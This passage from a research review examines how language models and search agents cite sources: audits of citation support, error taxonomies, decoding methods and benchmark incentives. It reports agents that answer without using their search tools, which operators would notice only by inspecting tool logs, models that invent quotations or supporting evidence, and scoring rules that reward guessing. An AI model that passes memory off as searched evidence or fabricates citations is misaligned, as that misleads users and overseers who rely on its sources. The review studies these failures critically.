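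All three open-weight models date from August 2025 or earlier, so the audit says little about recent ones such as GLM-5.3.

### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, using two closed models.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, relevant | GPT-5.4, supported | Claude Opus 4.6, relevant | Claude Opus 4.6, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
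| 2 | 100% | 78.6% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude, while relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model combining more pages is more likely to cite the wrong page for a fact.

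This is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out other explanations. A model that has read more pages may write more specific sentences, which are harder to support. It may also put more links on each sentence, and the pairwise scoring would then lower its score even if the links jointly supported the sentence. GPT-5.4's score also fell unevenly, by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 points between 10 and 100, and 20 points between 100 and 150.

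The samples again look small. GPT-5.4's published percentages require at least 14 citations at two calls and 120 at 150 calls. For Claude, the minimums are 5 and 19. If these minimums are the true counts, Claude's support fell from 4 of 5 citations to 11 of 19, which could easily be chance, although its scores decline fairly steadily across the seven settings. GPT-5.4's fall is too large to be chance unless a few bad reports dominate the sample.

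The test included no open-weight models. It would be simple to repeat with one, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can set the limit on tool calls.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) audited agents that search biomedical databases instead of the open web. The benchmark has 12,553 research questions that were unresolved when Jeong collected them, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease. An agent can call ten tools, including searches of PubMed and a clinical trial registry, for up to ten rounds. It cites papers and trials by ID number.

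The citation audit covers three open-weight models: GLM-5.1, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, and the Flash version of DeepSeek-V4. Of the 4,863 identifiers they cited, about 35 (0.7%) did not exist. GLM-5.1, the main judge, then assessed how far each real source supported the claim, based on the source's title and abstract. Claude Opus 4.7 repeated the assessment.

| Model | Identifiers that exist | Real citations judged | Full support | Partial support | No support | No support, second judge |
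|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.3% | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Jeong calls a citation "wrong-paper" when the source is real but gives no support for the claim. In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the PubMed number it gave belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

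The overall rate of 15.9% mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the citations. A simple average of the three models' rates is 30%, but GLM-5.1's rate is based on only 97 citations. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, and GLM-5.1 ranked itself last, so judge favoritism does not seem to be a problem.

The low rate of nonexistent identifiers can understate how often models invent them. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to some paper, and a made-up one will usually pass the existence check and be counted as a wrong paper instead. Trial registry numbers have many more gaps, which may be why GLM-5.1's nonexistent identifiers were mostly for trials. Jeong contrasts the 0.7% with a rate of about 54% for invented references in mathematical writing, but that difference may owe as much to the numbering as to the models.

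The share of citations with full support depends on the judge. GLM-5.1 found full support for 37.4%, while Claude found no support for 10.6% and partial support for about 28%, leaving roughly 61% with full support. When Jeong had 25 of the partial cases judged again as a strict yes or no, 10 became "no". Counting such cases as failures would raise the wrong-paper rate to as much as 25%.

Jeong, who is not a medical expert, also labeled 50 citations by hand. The sample deliberately included many suspected failures and disagreements, so its rates don't apply to the whole set. Jeong labeled 6 of the citations as wrong papers, while GLM-5.1 labeled 18 that way and Claude 11. The model judges may be too strict, or Jeong may have mistaken some papers on the right topic for ones that support the claim, as GPT-4o sometimes did at TREC. The paper leaves the question to medical experts, who have not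 yet checked the labels.

Answers with a wrong-paper citation were about as likely as other answers to pass a separate check for real cited evidence. Of those that passed, 73% also had at least one citation that supported its claim. A reader who happened to check that citation would get a misleadingly good impression of the other citations.

Jeong also had a language model write reference answers for some of the questions. Nearly all the PubMed IDs in these answers exist, but about 74% of roughly 360 citations did not support the claim they were cited for. Jeong therefore did not score citations against these answers, and anyone who builds a benchmark from model-written answers should check the references first.

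### Agents that stop searching

The same three agents often answered without searching. Jeong measured this on a general set of 1,969 questions and on a harder set of 525 from published lists of research priorities.

| Model | No tool used, general set | No tool used, harder set | No real attempt, general set | No real attempt, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 20.8% | 65.3% | 26.2% | 69.1% |
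| DeepSeek-V4 | 31.3% | 62.3% | 0.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | 19.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 26.3% |

On the harder questions, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 used no tool about two-thirds of the time. Qwen3.6's tool use hardly changed, so difficulty alone can't explain this. Some agents may give up when the databases return little. GLM-5.1 answered 43.9% of questions about medical AI without tools but only 10.5% of those about cancer, and Jeong suggests that the databases have less material on medical AI.

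An agent that answers from memory is working closed-book, even though its operator has connected a search tool. The operator would notice only by inspecting the record of tool calls. Declining to answer an open question can be reasonable, but an agent that has not searched cannot tell whether someone has recently settled it.

It is less clear whether searching would have produced better answers. Jeong scored answers with a checklist of five to eight points per question, such as mentioning a particular mechanism or stating that no trial has taken place. A question counts as solved if the answer earns at least half of the weighted points. On 657 hard questions, GLM-5.1 solved 26.6% with tools and 30.8% without, and the confidence intervals overlap. The closed GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% with tools and 60.8% without.

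On the points that required real evidence, GLM-5.1 scored 17.1% with tools and 19.3% without. These results do not show that search is useless for support, because the judge that applies the checklist is given the answer and the tool calls but does not open the cited papers. A famous paper recalled from memory can therefore earn the same credit as one the agent has just read.

The other closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, solved 48.6% and 37.4%. Among open-weight models not used to select the questions, GLM-5 solved 26.1% and Qwen3.5-397B 22.8%. The comparison is biased against open-weight models, though, because Jeong selected the 657 questions from those that GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 had all failed in an earlier run, and related models probably share some of their weaknesses.

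### A gap or a trade-off

A trade-off between relevance and support means that changing a system to improve one makes the other worse. High relevance alongside low support shows only a gap, which developers might be able to close by improving support without reducing relevance.

The audit by Onweller and colleagues shows a gap between relevance and support but no trade-off. The two were positively correlated, at about 0.67 across all 14 models and about 0.58 among the 11 closed models. In the search-depth experiment, GPT-5.4's support fell by 62 points with no gain in relevance, which started at 100%.

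Comparing different models is a poor test of this trade-off, since a better model may do better at everything. An earlier study that found a negative relationship has the same weakness. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people assess four closed search products in early 2023, with 1,450 queries for each. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of statements, and 74.5% of citations supported their statement. Before seeing an answer's citations, the assessors also rated how useful the answer seemed on a five-point scale.

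| System | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.96, but it comes from four systems whose usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. The systems also differ in their models, search programs and willingness to answer, and any of these differences could have produced the correlation.

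Liu and colleagues suggest that systems with high precision stayed close to the wording of their sources, even when those sources did not answer the question. For example, when a user asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution that its citations supported but that were irrelevant to the question. In such cases, support conflicts with the relevance of the *answer* to the question. Onweller and colleagues measured the relevance of the *source* to the claim, and a copied sentence scores well on that measure.

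### Citing during or after writing

A better test keeps the model the same and changes only the citation method. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They compared citations the model wrote as part of its answer with citations the system added to a finished draft.

The researchers compared the citations in the responses with those listed in each dataset. *Correctness* is the F1 score against that list, and *coverage* is the share of listed citations that appear in the response. These measures differ slightly from support and relevance, but a system that cited more sources less accurately would show the same kind of trade-off.

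The table shows a basic method with retrieval and a more elaborate one, both for citing during writing and for citing afterwards. The more elaborate method for citing during writing has the model reason through the evidence step by step. The one for citing afterwards retrieves evidence for the draft, then attaches and verifies citations.

| Dataset and method | During: correctness | During: coverage | After: correctness | After: coverage |
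|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, basic | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| ALCE, elaborate | 20.5% | 37.2% | 42.2% | 74.8% |
| Long documents, basic | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.3% | 78.0% |
| Long documents, elaborate | 12.1% | 65.2% | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| Scientific sentences, basic | 28.2% | 80.2% | 27.2% | 81.4% |
| Scientific sentences, elaborate | 27.2% | 97.0% | 25.9% | 98.9% |
| FEVER fact-checking, basic | 76.9% | 70.2% | 67.1% | 75.4% |
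| FEVER fact-checking, elaborate | 93.7% | 27.2% | 76.6% | 74.4% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Adding citations after writing the answer gave higher coverage in all eight comparisons and lower correctness in six, though the loss was more than 1.5 points in only three. On ALCE, citing afterwards was better on both measures.

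The largest trade-off is in the last row, where citing during writing gained 17 points of correctness and lost 47 of coverage. The drop in coverage comes from the step-by-step method and does not seem to be caused by the timing of the citations. The basic method also cites during writing, and it scored 76.9% and 70.2%, almost the same as the elaborate method for citing afterwards.

The coverage scores need some caution. Saxena and colleagues define coverage in almost the same words as recall, yet on FEVER the step-by-step method had a recall of 88.1% and a coverage of 27.2%, so the two must differ in a way the definitions leave out. Recall may have counted only responses with citations while coverage counted all of them, which would mean the method cited rarely but accurately.

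Another odd result comes from ALCE, where adding citations after the answer was written, without retrieval, reached 88.1% correctness, compared with 34.0% with retrieval. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that retrieval is the main source of citation quality. Two library experts also checked 100 responses for each method and dataset. They found every claim supported in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written along with the answer. These averages cover different sets of methods, so they are weak evidence about the effect of timing alone.

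#### Choosing a document and quoting from it

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, came closer to separating relevance from support. Their framework, FullCite, requires the model to follow each claim with a document number and a word-for-word quotation from that document. They tested it on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, both open-weight, with three ways of getting the citations:

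- *Prompted*: the instructions describe the format, and the model may or may not follow it.
- *Constrained*: while the model writes a quotation, a program blocks any next word that would depart from the text of the document.
- *Repaired*: the model writes freely, and afterwards a program replaces an inexact quotation with the closest passage in the cited document, provided that enough of the words match.

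Document F1 compares the cited documents with those listed as evidence and is closer to a measure of relevance. Quotation F1 makes the same comparison for quoted passages and is closer to a measure of support.

| Dataset and model | Documents: prompted | Documents: constrained | Documents: repaired | Quotations: prompted | Quotations: constrained | Quotations: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
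| ASQA, Qwen | 33.9 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| ASQA, Gemma | 18.2 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical), Qwen | 58.1 | 43.4 | 49.3 | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical), Gemma | 36.6 | 38.9 | 43.4 | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| ExpertQA, Qwen | 56.4 | 65.8 | 53.9 | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| ExpertQA, Gemma | 42.2 | 56.1 | 44.2 | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Switching from prompts to one of the other two methods raised both scores in seven of twelve comparisons and moved them in opposite directions in the other five. Four of those five are on BioASQ, where Qwen cited fewer of the right documents but quoted better passages, and Gemma did the reverse. The two models should not have moved in opposite directions on the same questions if better quotations required worse choices of document.

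The quotation scores stayed well below the document scores in every row. Models also cited earlier documents more often, with 81.8% of citations going to the first two of the five documents BioASQ supplies per question.

Yeginbergen and colleagues report a different trade-off, between finding the right passage and the quotation's similarity to the claim, which they measured with embeddings. For Qwen, repairing the quotations raised quotation F1 on all three datasets but lowered similarity by 4 to 8 points. For Gemma on ASQA, it raised quotation F1 by 29 points and similarity by 10. They advise caution, because a model that writes a claim and its quotation together will tend to make them alike, whether or not the source supports the claim. A partly made-up quotation could therefore score higher on similarity than the real passage that replaces it.

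The ASQA gains may be overstated. The system refused to answer when a constrained or repaired answer still had invalid citations after three retries, which happened for around 40% of ASQA questions. If the scores for constrained and repaired answers leave out those refusals, they cover an easier set of questions than the prompted scores do.

### Blending two predictions

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, tried to improve support by changing how a model picks each word. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Normally these probabilities depend on the question, the retrieved passages, the answer so far and what the model learned in training. Grounded Decoding computes a second set from the same passages and partial answer, but without the question, and combines the two. The method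 requires no further training.

For each new token, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the full prompt to get $p_{\text{full}}(w)$, the probability of each possible token $w$.
2. Run it again without the question to get $p_{\text{doc}}(w)$.
3. Measure how much the two disagree. The conflict score $c$ is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, scaled to run from 0 (identical) to 1.
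4. Compute the grounding strength $\rho = \rho_{\max} \times r \times c$. Here $\rho_{\max}$ is a constant tuned in advance, and $r$, between 0 and 1, is higher when the search program gave the passages high relevance scores. The value of $r$ stays the same for the whole answer.
5. Convert the strength to a weight $\eta = \rho/(1+\rho)$ and blend the two predictions:

$$q(w) = \frac{p_{\text{full}}(w)^{1-\eta} \; p_{\text{doc}}(w)^{\eta}}{Z},$$

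where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

6. Choose a token from $q$, add it to both versions of the partial answer, and repeat.

The formula comes from an optimization problem. It gives the unique distribution $q$ that minimizes

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{full}}) + \rho \, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{doc}}),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is a penalty for differing from each prediction. If $\rho = 0$, the result is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. As $\rho$ grows, $q$ approaches the prediction made without the question. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, a token that either version considers very unlikely stays unlikely. An ordinary average would let it through if the other version strongly favored it.

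In a biography that Shihab and colleagues traced, the weight $\eta$ was 0.06 for "The" and 0.08 for "was", but 0.66 for the birth year "1947" and 0.64 for the birthplace "Trieste". So the method mostly leaves ordinary sentence structure alone and intervenes on facts, where the model's memory and the passages are more likely to differ.

As an example with invented probabilities, suppose a birth-year token has only two candidates, 1947 and 1949. With the full prompt, the model gives 1947 a 30% chance and 1949 a 70% chance, perhaps because it memorized the wrong year. With the passages alone, it gives 1947 a 90% chance and 1949 a 10% chance. The conflict score is then about 0.30. In the traced biography, $\rho$ was about 3.1 times the conflict score, and the same ratio here gives $\rho \approx 0.92$ and $\eta \approx 0.48$. The blended probability of 1947 is about 65%, which makes the year in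 the passages the more likely candidate.

#### Results and limits

Shihab and colleagues tested only Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared the method with ordinary retrieval and with six other ways of adjusting token probabilities, all using the same passages and prompts. One of the six, context-aware decoding (CAD), favors tokens that become more likely when the passages are present. CoCoA, which adapts the strength of a similar adjustment, performed best of the six.

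| Method | ALCE correctness | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation F1 | Supported facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 42.5% | 45.1% | 50.2% | 47.5 | 71.2% |
| CAD | 44.2% | 48.3% | 51.5% | 49.8 | 74.5% |
| CoCoA | 47.2% | 53.5% | 54.8% | 54.1 | 79.5% |
| Grounded Decoding, fixed weight | 48.5% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 55.8 | 81.2% |
| Grounded Decoding, varying weight | 50.2% | 58.4% | 58.9% | 58.6 | 84.5% |

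Every measure improved, so in this test better support did not make the answers less correct. The average number of facts in a biography fell slightly, from 24.5 to 23.4, but supported facts rose from about 17 to 20 and unsupported ones fell from about 7 to just under 4. The improvement therefore did not come simply from including fewer facts.

Most of the gain comes from the prediction made without the question. When Shihab and colleagues replaced it with one made from the question alone, citation F1 fell from 58.6 to 51.2. Replacing the multiplication with an ordinary average lowered the score by less than two points. The fixed weight already gave about three-quarters of the improvement in citation F1 over ordinary retrieval.

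The method avoids the trade-off at the weight Shihab and colleagues chose, but not at every weight. They report that very large weights can make answers less specific, especially for questions that call for explanation beyond the retrieved facts. This follows from the formula, in which the blended prediction depends less on the question as the weight increases. With a high enough weight, the model would continue the passages instead of answering the user, much as Bing Chat did with biological evolution. The paper doesn't separately score whether an answer addresses the question, so ALCE correctness has to serve as a proxy.

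The second prediction also becomes ambiguous if the passages describe several people, because it is made without the question that would identify which of them the answer is about. If the search returns a wrong or malicious page, the method will make the model follow that page more closely.

Running the model twice doubles the time per token, from 12.5 to 25 milliseconds. The method also needs the probability of every possible token at each step. Someone running an open-weight model can get these probabilities, but companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide them in full.

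## Error analyses: the forms unsupported detail takes

Audits count unsupported claims. Several teams have also labelled errors one at a time to learn what is wrong with those claims. Most of the errors they found change or extend something real, such as a threshold that is slightly off, a detail credited to a source that doesn't contain it, or a tentative finding presented as firm. The teams used different tasks and categories, so their percentages can't be combined into one ranking.

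### RAGTruth's four labels

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six models the same 2,965 tasks. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described businesses from structured data, and summarized news articles. In each response, two annotators marked every stretch that the supplied text did not support and gave it one of four labels.

| Label | Supplied text | Response |
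|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Restaurant reservations: false | The restaurant takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | A law bars "disparaging" trademarks | The law bars "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident addition | Takeout: true | Customers can get takeout and delivery |
| Subtle addition | "Amazing happy hour" | Happy hour runs daily from 4 to 7 pm |

The distinction between evident and subtle is unclear. Niu and colleagues illustrate a subtle addition with invented opening hours, which look evident. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of the marked stretches of text.

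The table shows the share of responses with at least one marked error for the four open-weight models, with GPT-4 for comparison. All of these models date from 2023, so the rates don't describe current models.

| Model | Questions | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama-2 13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama-2 70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% |
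| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 28.1% | 7.8% |

In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026), additions outweighed conflicts, making up 92.5% of the characters of unsupported text in answers to questions and 66% in summaries. Counting characters gives additions somewhat more weight, because an addition can fill a sentence while a conflict may be a single word. In the question-answering task, annotators noted that about 29% of the unsupported stretches might be correct even though the passages did not contain them.

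Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found many errors that the original annotators had missed. In *RT4CHART*, they had a language model recheck 2,675 of the responses, then reviewed the 1,546 where its verdict differed from the human labels. They added 3,540 error spans, including some in 676 responses that previously had none. Of the new spans, 38.6% were generalizations beyond the source, 25.4% were errors of number or logic, 17.5% were inferences stated as fact, and 8.1% came from prior knowledge overriding the text. In one example of the last kind, the model changed a plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" in the source to "John Doe".

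The rates in the table are therefore probably too low. The new percentages describe only the errors the first annotators missed, which are likely to be the subtler ones. Yu and colleagues were also building an error detector, which they later scored against these labels, so an independent team should repeat the relabelling.

### Labels on newer models

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed error labels for a newer open-weight model. Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, an Arabic-centered model from 2025, answered 4,000 questions from memory on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Subject experts found at least one error in 44.7% of the answers and marked 2,419 errors in total. Of these, 58.9% contradicted an established fact, 27.4% involved wrong or missing evidence, such as a misattributed statement, and 11.1% were invented entities, sources,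 events or explanations.

The mix of errors depended heavily on the subject. Contradictions made up 92.6% of the errors in science, while problems with evidence made up 60.9% of those in Islamic knowledge, where answers often cite verses and authorities. When asked which chapter of the Quran has two places for prostration, Fanar correctly named al-Hajj and verse 18 but gave the second verse as 29 instead of 77.

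Contradictions are the most common error here, while additions are the most common in RAGTruth, partly because the answers were checked against different reference material. Annotators with three short passages can often tell only that a wrong detail is missing from them, while an expert with many reference works can show that it contradicts a source. Fanar is one small model working in Arabic, so its percentages may not apply to larger open-weight models.

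A similar, more recent study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), had the closed model GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A physician confirmed 59 distinct errors among the claims an automatic checker had flagged.

| Error | Share of 59 |
|---|---|
| Wrong numeric threshold | 42.4% |
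| Wrong strength or direction of a recommendation | 23.7% |
| Wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence | 13.6% |
| Wrong patient group | 10.2% |
| Guideline section cited for something it does not contain | 10.2% |

### Common forms

*References with real parts.* Some false references credit real authors with a title they never wrote. In Naser's audit, a reference with the right authors and year but an entirely wrong title would score 40 out of 100. About 36% of the failed references, or about 15% of all references, scored between 30 and 64, though this range also includes other mixtures of true and false parts.

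In law, the source itself is usually real. *Place Matters* (2025) reports that only 0.5% of three models' responses about local law named a law that does not exist. The other errors cited nonexistent sections of real laws or summarized real laws falsely. The models drew on 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, and a short list of well-known statutes is much easier to memorize than millions of papers.

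Some errors add an unsupported detail to a real source. The happy hour with invented times is one example. Another is the claim in HalluHard that the SimpleQA benchmark gathers time-sensitive questions, when the SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change. This form is the most common in RAGTruth, and a reader who recognizes the source has little reason to suspect the added detail.

*Invented numbers, dates and quotations.* Wrong numbers tend to be close to the right ones. The guideline on atrial fibrillation sets a threshold of 170 beats per minute for one kind of episode, but GPT-5.4 gave 175 in two answers. Invented quotations are common in some open-weight models. In ResearchQA, 30% of gpt-oss-120b's quotations did not match the paper.

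*Merged facts.* A model can join two true statements into one that no source supports. In RAGTruth, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The response said the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32. Another source reported 100 sick people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, but the response said "100 passengers and 5 crew". Models can also merge facts from different documents, but none of these classifications has a separate label for it, so its frequency is unknown.

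Some responses state hedged findings as certain. One news article in RAGTruth, about whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation, said the fraternity would have to establish damages. The response stated that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". With the heart guidelines, the equivalent error is changing "should be considered" to "is recommended". The 23.7% share for strength and direction may overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because Masimov and colleagues had instructed GPT-5.4 not to hedge.

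People make this error too. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that counted how many focus groups researchers typically use but did not recommend a number. The team behind that study checked 205 articles that referred to it and found that about half had presented its count as a recommendation.

*Invented evidence against a false premise.* A model may correctly reject a false premise but invent evidence for the rejection. Asked about the placebo group in a study that had none, it might answer that there was no such group and support this with an invented quotation from the paper. Imran and Solanky designed their false-premise score to catch this error, but the score also counts other invented quotations, so it doesn't show how often this one occurs.

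### Values that belong to another state

A wrong answer can also be the correct value for a different case. Income limits for Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes, differ by state and are given as percentages of the federal poverty level. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for three of these limits in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's 405% as New Mexico's limit for infants.

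Other cases are harder to classify. Claude gave 41% as Oklahoma's limit for parents. That is Iowa's current limit, which suggests the model confused the two states, but it was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018, so the answer may have been out of date. If every wrong answer that equals another state's value counts as a mix-up, Claude made 37 in 153 questions and GPT-5.6 Sol made 47. After Feng excluded answers that also matched the right state's own current or earlier figures, the counts fell to 10 and 25.

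In *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) extended the test to nine models, seven of them open-weight, and kept the 981 wrong answers that a model gave twice. The evaluator attributes a wrong answer to other states only if at least one collected record has the same value as the answer and every record with that value belongs to another state.

When $R$ contained only other states' current limits, 575 answers (58.6%) met this test. When $R$ also contained federal benchmarks and the correct state's earlier limits and related figures, 325 (33.1%) did. The models' answers were the same in both counts, but 250 no longer met the test because they matched at least one of the added figures as well as another state's limit.

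Some of this drop is automatic, because more records produce more accidental matches. To measure this, Feng shuffled each model's answers among the states and repeated the count. The share then fell by 15.1 percentage points, compared with 25.5 for the unshuffled answers. The remaining 10.3 points (the figures are rounded) suggest a real link between the wrong answers and the records of the state in question.

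That link appears mainly in the better models. The drop beyond chance was 32 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 28 for Claude and 20 for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B showed no such drop. Both answered only about 3% of questions correctly, and each gave a single number for more than half of them. When a model repeats a number that often, a match with some state's limit is very weak evidence of what it has learned.

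#### Why a match does not identify the source

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer that matches a value in both record $a$ and record $b$. The evaluator has the same question, answer and records whichever record the model learned the value from. Any method that uses only these must return the same verdict in both cases, so a method that names one source is wrong in at least one of them. If $k$ sources match and the true source is among them, picking one at random is right with probability $1/k$. The true source may be missing because the evaluator's records are incomplete, or there may be no source because the model guessed the value.

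Feng checked this with answers whose origin was known. For 38 questions, Feng included the state's own 2018 limit in the prompt and kept the answers that repeated it. When the evaluator's records covered only other states' current limits, about half of these answers were misclassified as cross-state errors.

The same problem applies to citations, where finding the number on the cited page does not establish source dependence.

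A value can also come from the wrong version of the right document. Feng rescored 11 models' published answers to questions about French tax law on particular dates, for which the search had returned only current law. Of the wrong answers, 59.9% gave an amount that appears in the current version but not in the version that applied. A citation to the current law would be real and on topic, and would contain the number, but it would still be wrong for the date in the question.

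### Why wrong details sound confident

One explanation is fluent completion. A model may have learned that a guideline sets a heart-rate threshold without having firmly learned the number. When it writes a sentence stating the threshold, some plausible number will still have the highest probability, and the finished sentence reads the same whether that probability was 95% or 20%.

The errors fit this explanation. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), most of the wrong numbers in one collection of model answers had as many digits as the right ones. Wrong names in another collection tended to be of the same type as the right ones, such as one former Japanese prime minister in place of another. Of 620 wrong answers across the two collections, only one contained a slip typical of human writers, such as a mistyped digit or a wrong unit. The evidence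 on numbers is weaker than the evidence on names because the errors in the number collection were deliberately induced.

Filling in half-known facts does not explain every error. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave an outdated limit for parents in about a quarter of states and repeated it when asked again. The models may have learned the old limit well but not the change to it.

The second explanation concerns incentives. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's initial training builds in some errors. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that saw one only once has little basis for telling it from a plausible alternative. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least about 20% wrong.

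Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual scoring discourages it. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

from guessing, which beats refusing whenever

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers ($\lambda = 0$), so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. The AA-Omniscience index subtracts wrong answers from right ones ($\lambda = 1$), so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With $\lambda = 3$, the threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a threshold in the question.

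The paper's evidence on incentives is a survey of ten prominent benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know". The arithmetic is sound, but the survey does not show how much of the problem the scoring causes. Measuring that would require training the same model under two scoring rules.

The argument explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it fits less well with the many unsupported details in otherwise correct answers. A benchmark that checks only the name of the Quran chapter gives no extra credit for verse numbers and no penalty for wrong ones, so the scoring may better explain why such details remain after training than why they appear.

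RAGTruth's question-answering prompt let models decline, telling them exactly what to reply if the passages were insufficient, but this did not solve the problem. In *Paper Pilot* (2026), two closed models instead had to write cited text on subtopics that the supplied papers did not cover. Without special rules, they flagged none of the 90 unsupported subtopics. Neither result tests the theory directly, because a prompt does not change what training has already rewarded.

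### Which checks catch which errors

The table assumes that the judge in the last column has the relevant text of the cited source.

| Form | Looking up the source | Searching for a quotation | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with real parts | Catches it | No help | No text to judge |
| Added detail | Misses it | Only if quoted | Usually catches it |
| Wrong number or date | Misses it | Only if quoted | Catches many |
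| Invented quotation | Misses it | Catches it | Can miss it |
| Merged facts | Misses it | Misses it | Unreliable |
| Hedge removed | Misses it | Only if quoted | Often misses it |
| Value from another state or year | Misses it | Misses it | Only if the text shows the state or year |
| Invented evidence against a false premise | Misses it | Catches it if quoted | Can miss it |

Which errors an automatic checker catches depends on how it works. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* compares a model's internal representations of the answer and the source. It found 76% of evident additions and 83% of subtle ones, but only 16% of evident conflicts and 18% of subtle ones, probably because an addition looks unlike anything in the source, while a conflicting detail closely resembles the text it contradicts.

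Models that read both texts do better on numbers but have trouble judging how fully a source supports a claim. Liu and colleagues had eight models sort 1,453 citations into correct ones and nine kinds of error. Annotators had planted most of the errors. With reasoning switched on, F1 scores were 0.92 to 0.99 for citations with no evidence at all and 0.73 to 0.87 for wrong numbers, but only 0.28 to 0.53 for overgeneralizations and 0.19 to 0.43 for claims that the source supported only in part. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5 397B, averaged 60.1% across the categories, compared with 59.1% for the best closed model, GPT-6.1-sol.

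These scores measure whether a model identified the right kind of error, which is harder than detecting that something is wrong. Liu and colleagues report averages of 92% to 97% when the model only has to choose between correct and incorrect. But they also report F1 scores of at most 0.86 for correct citations, which would cap the averages at 93%, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

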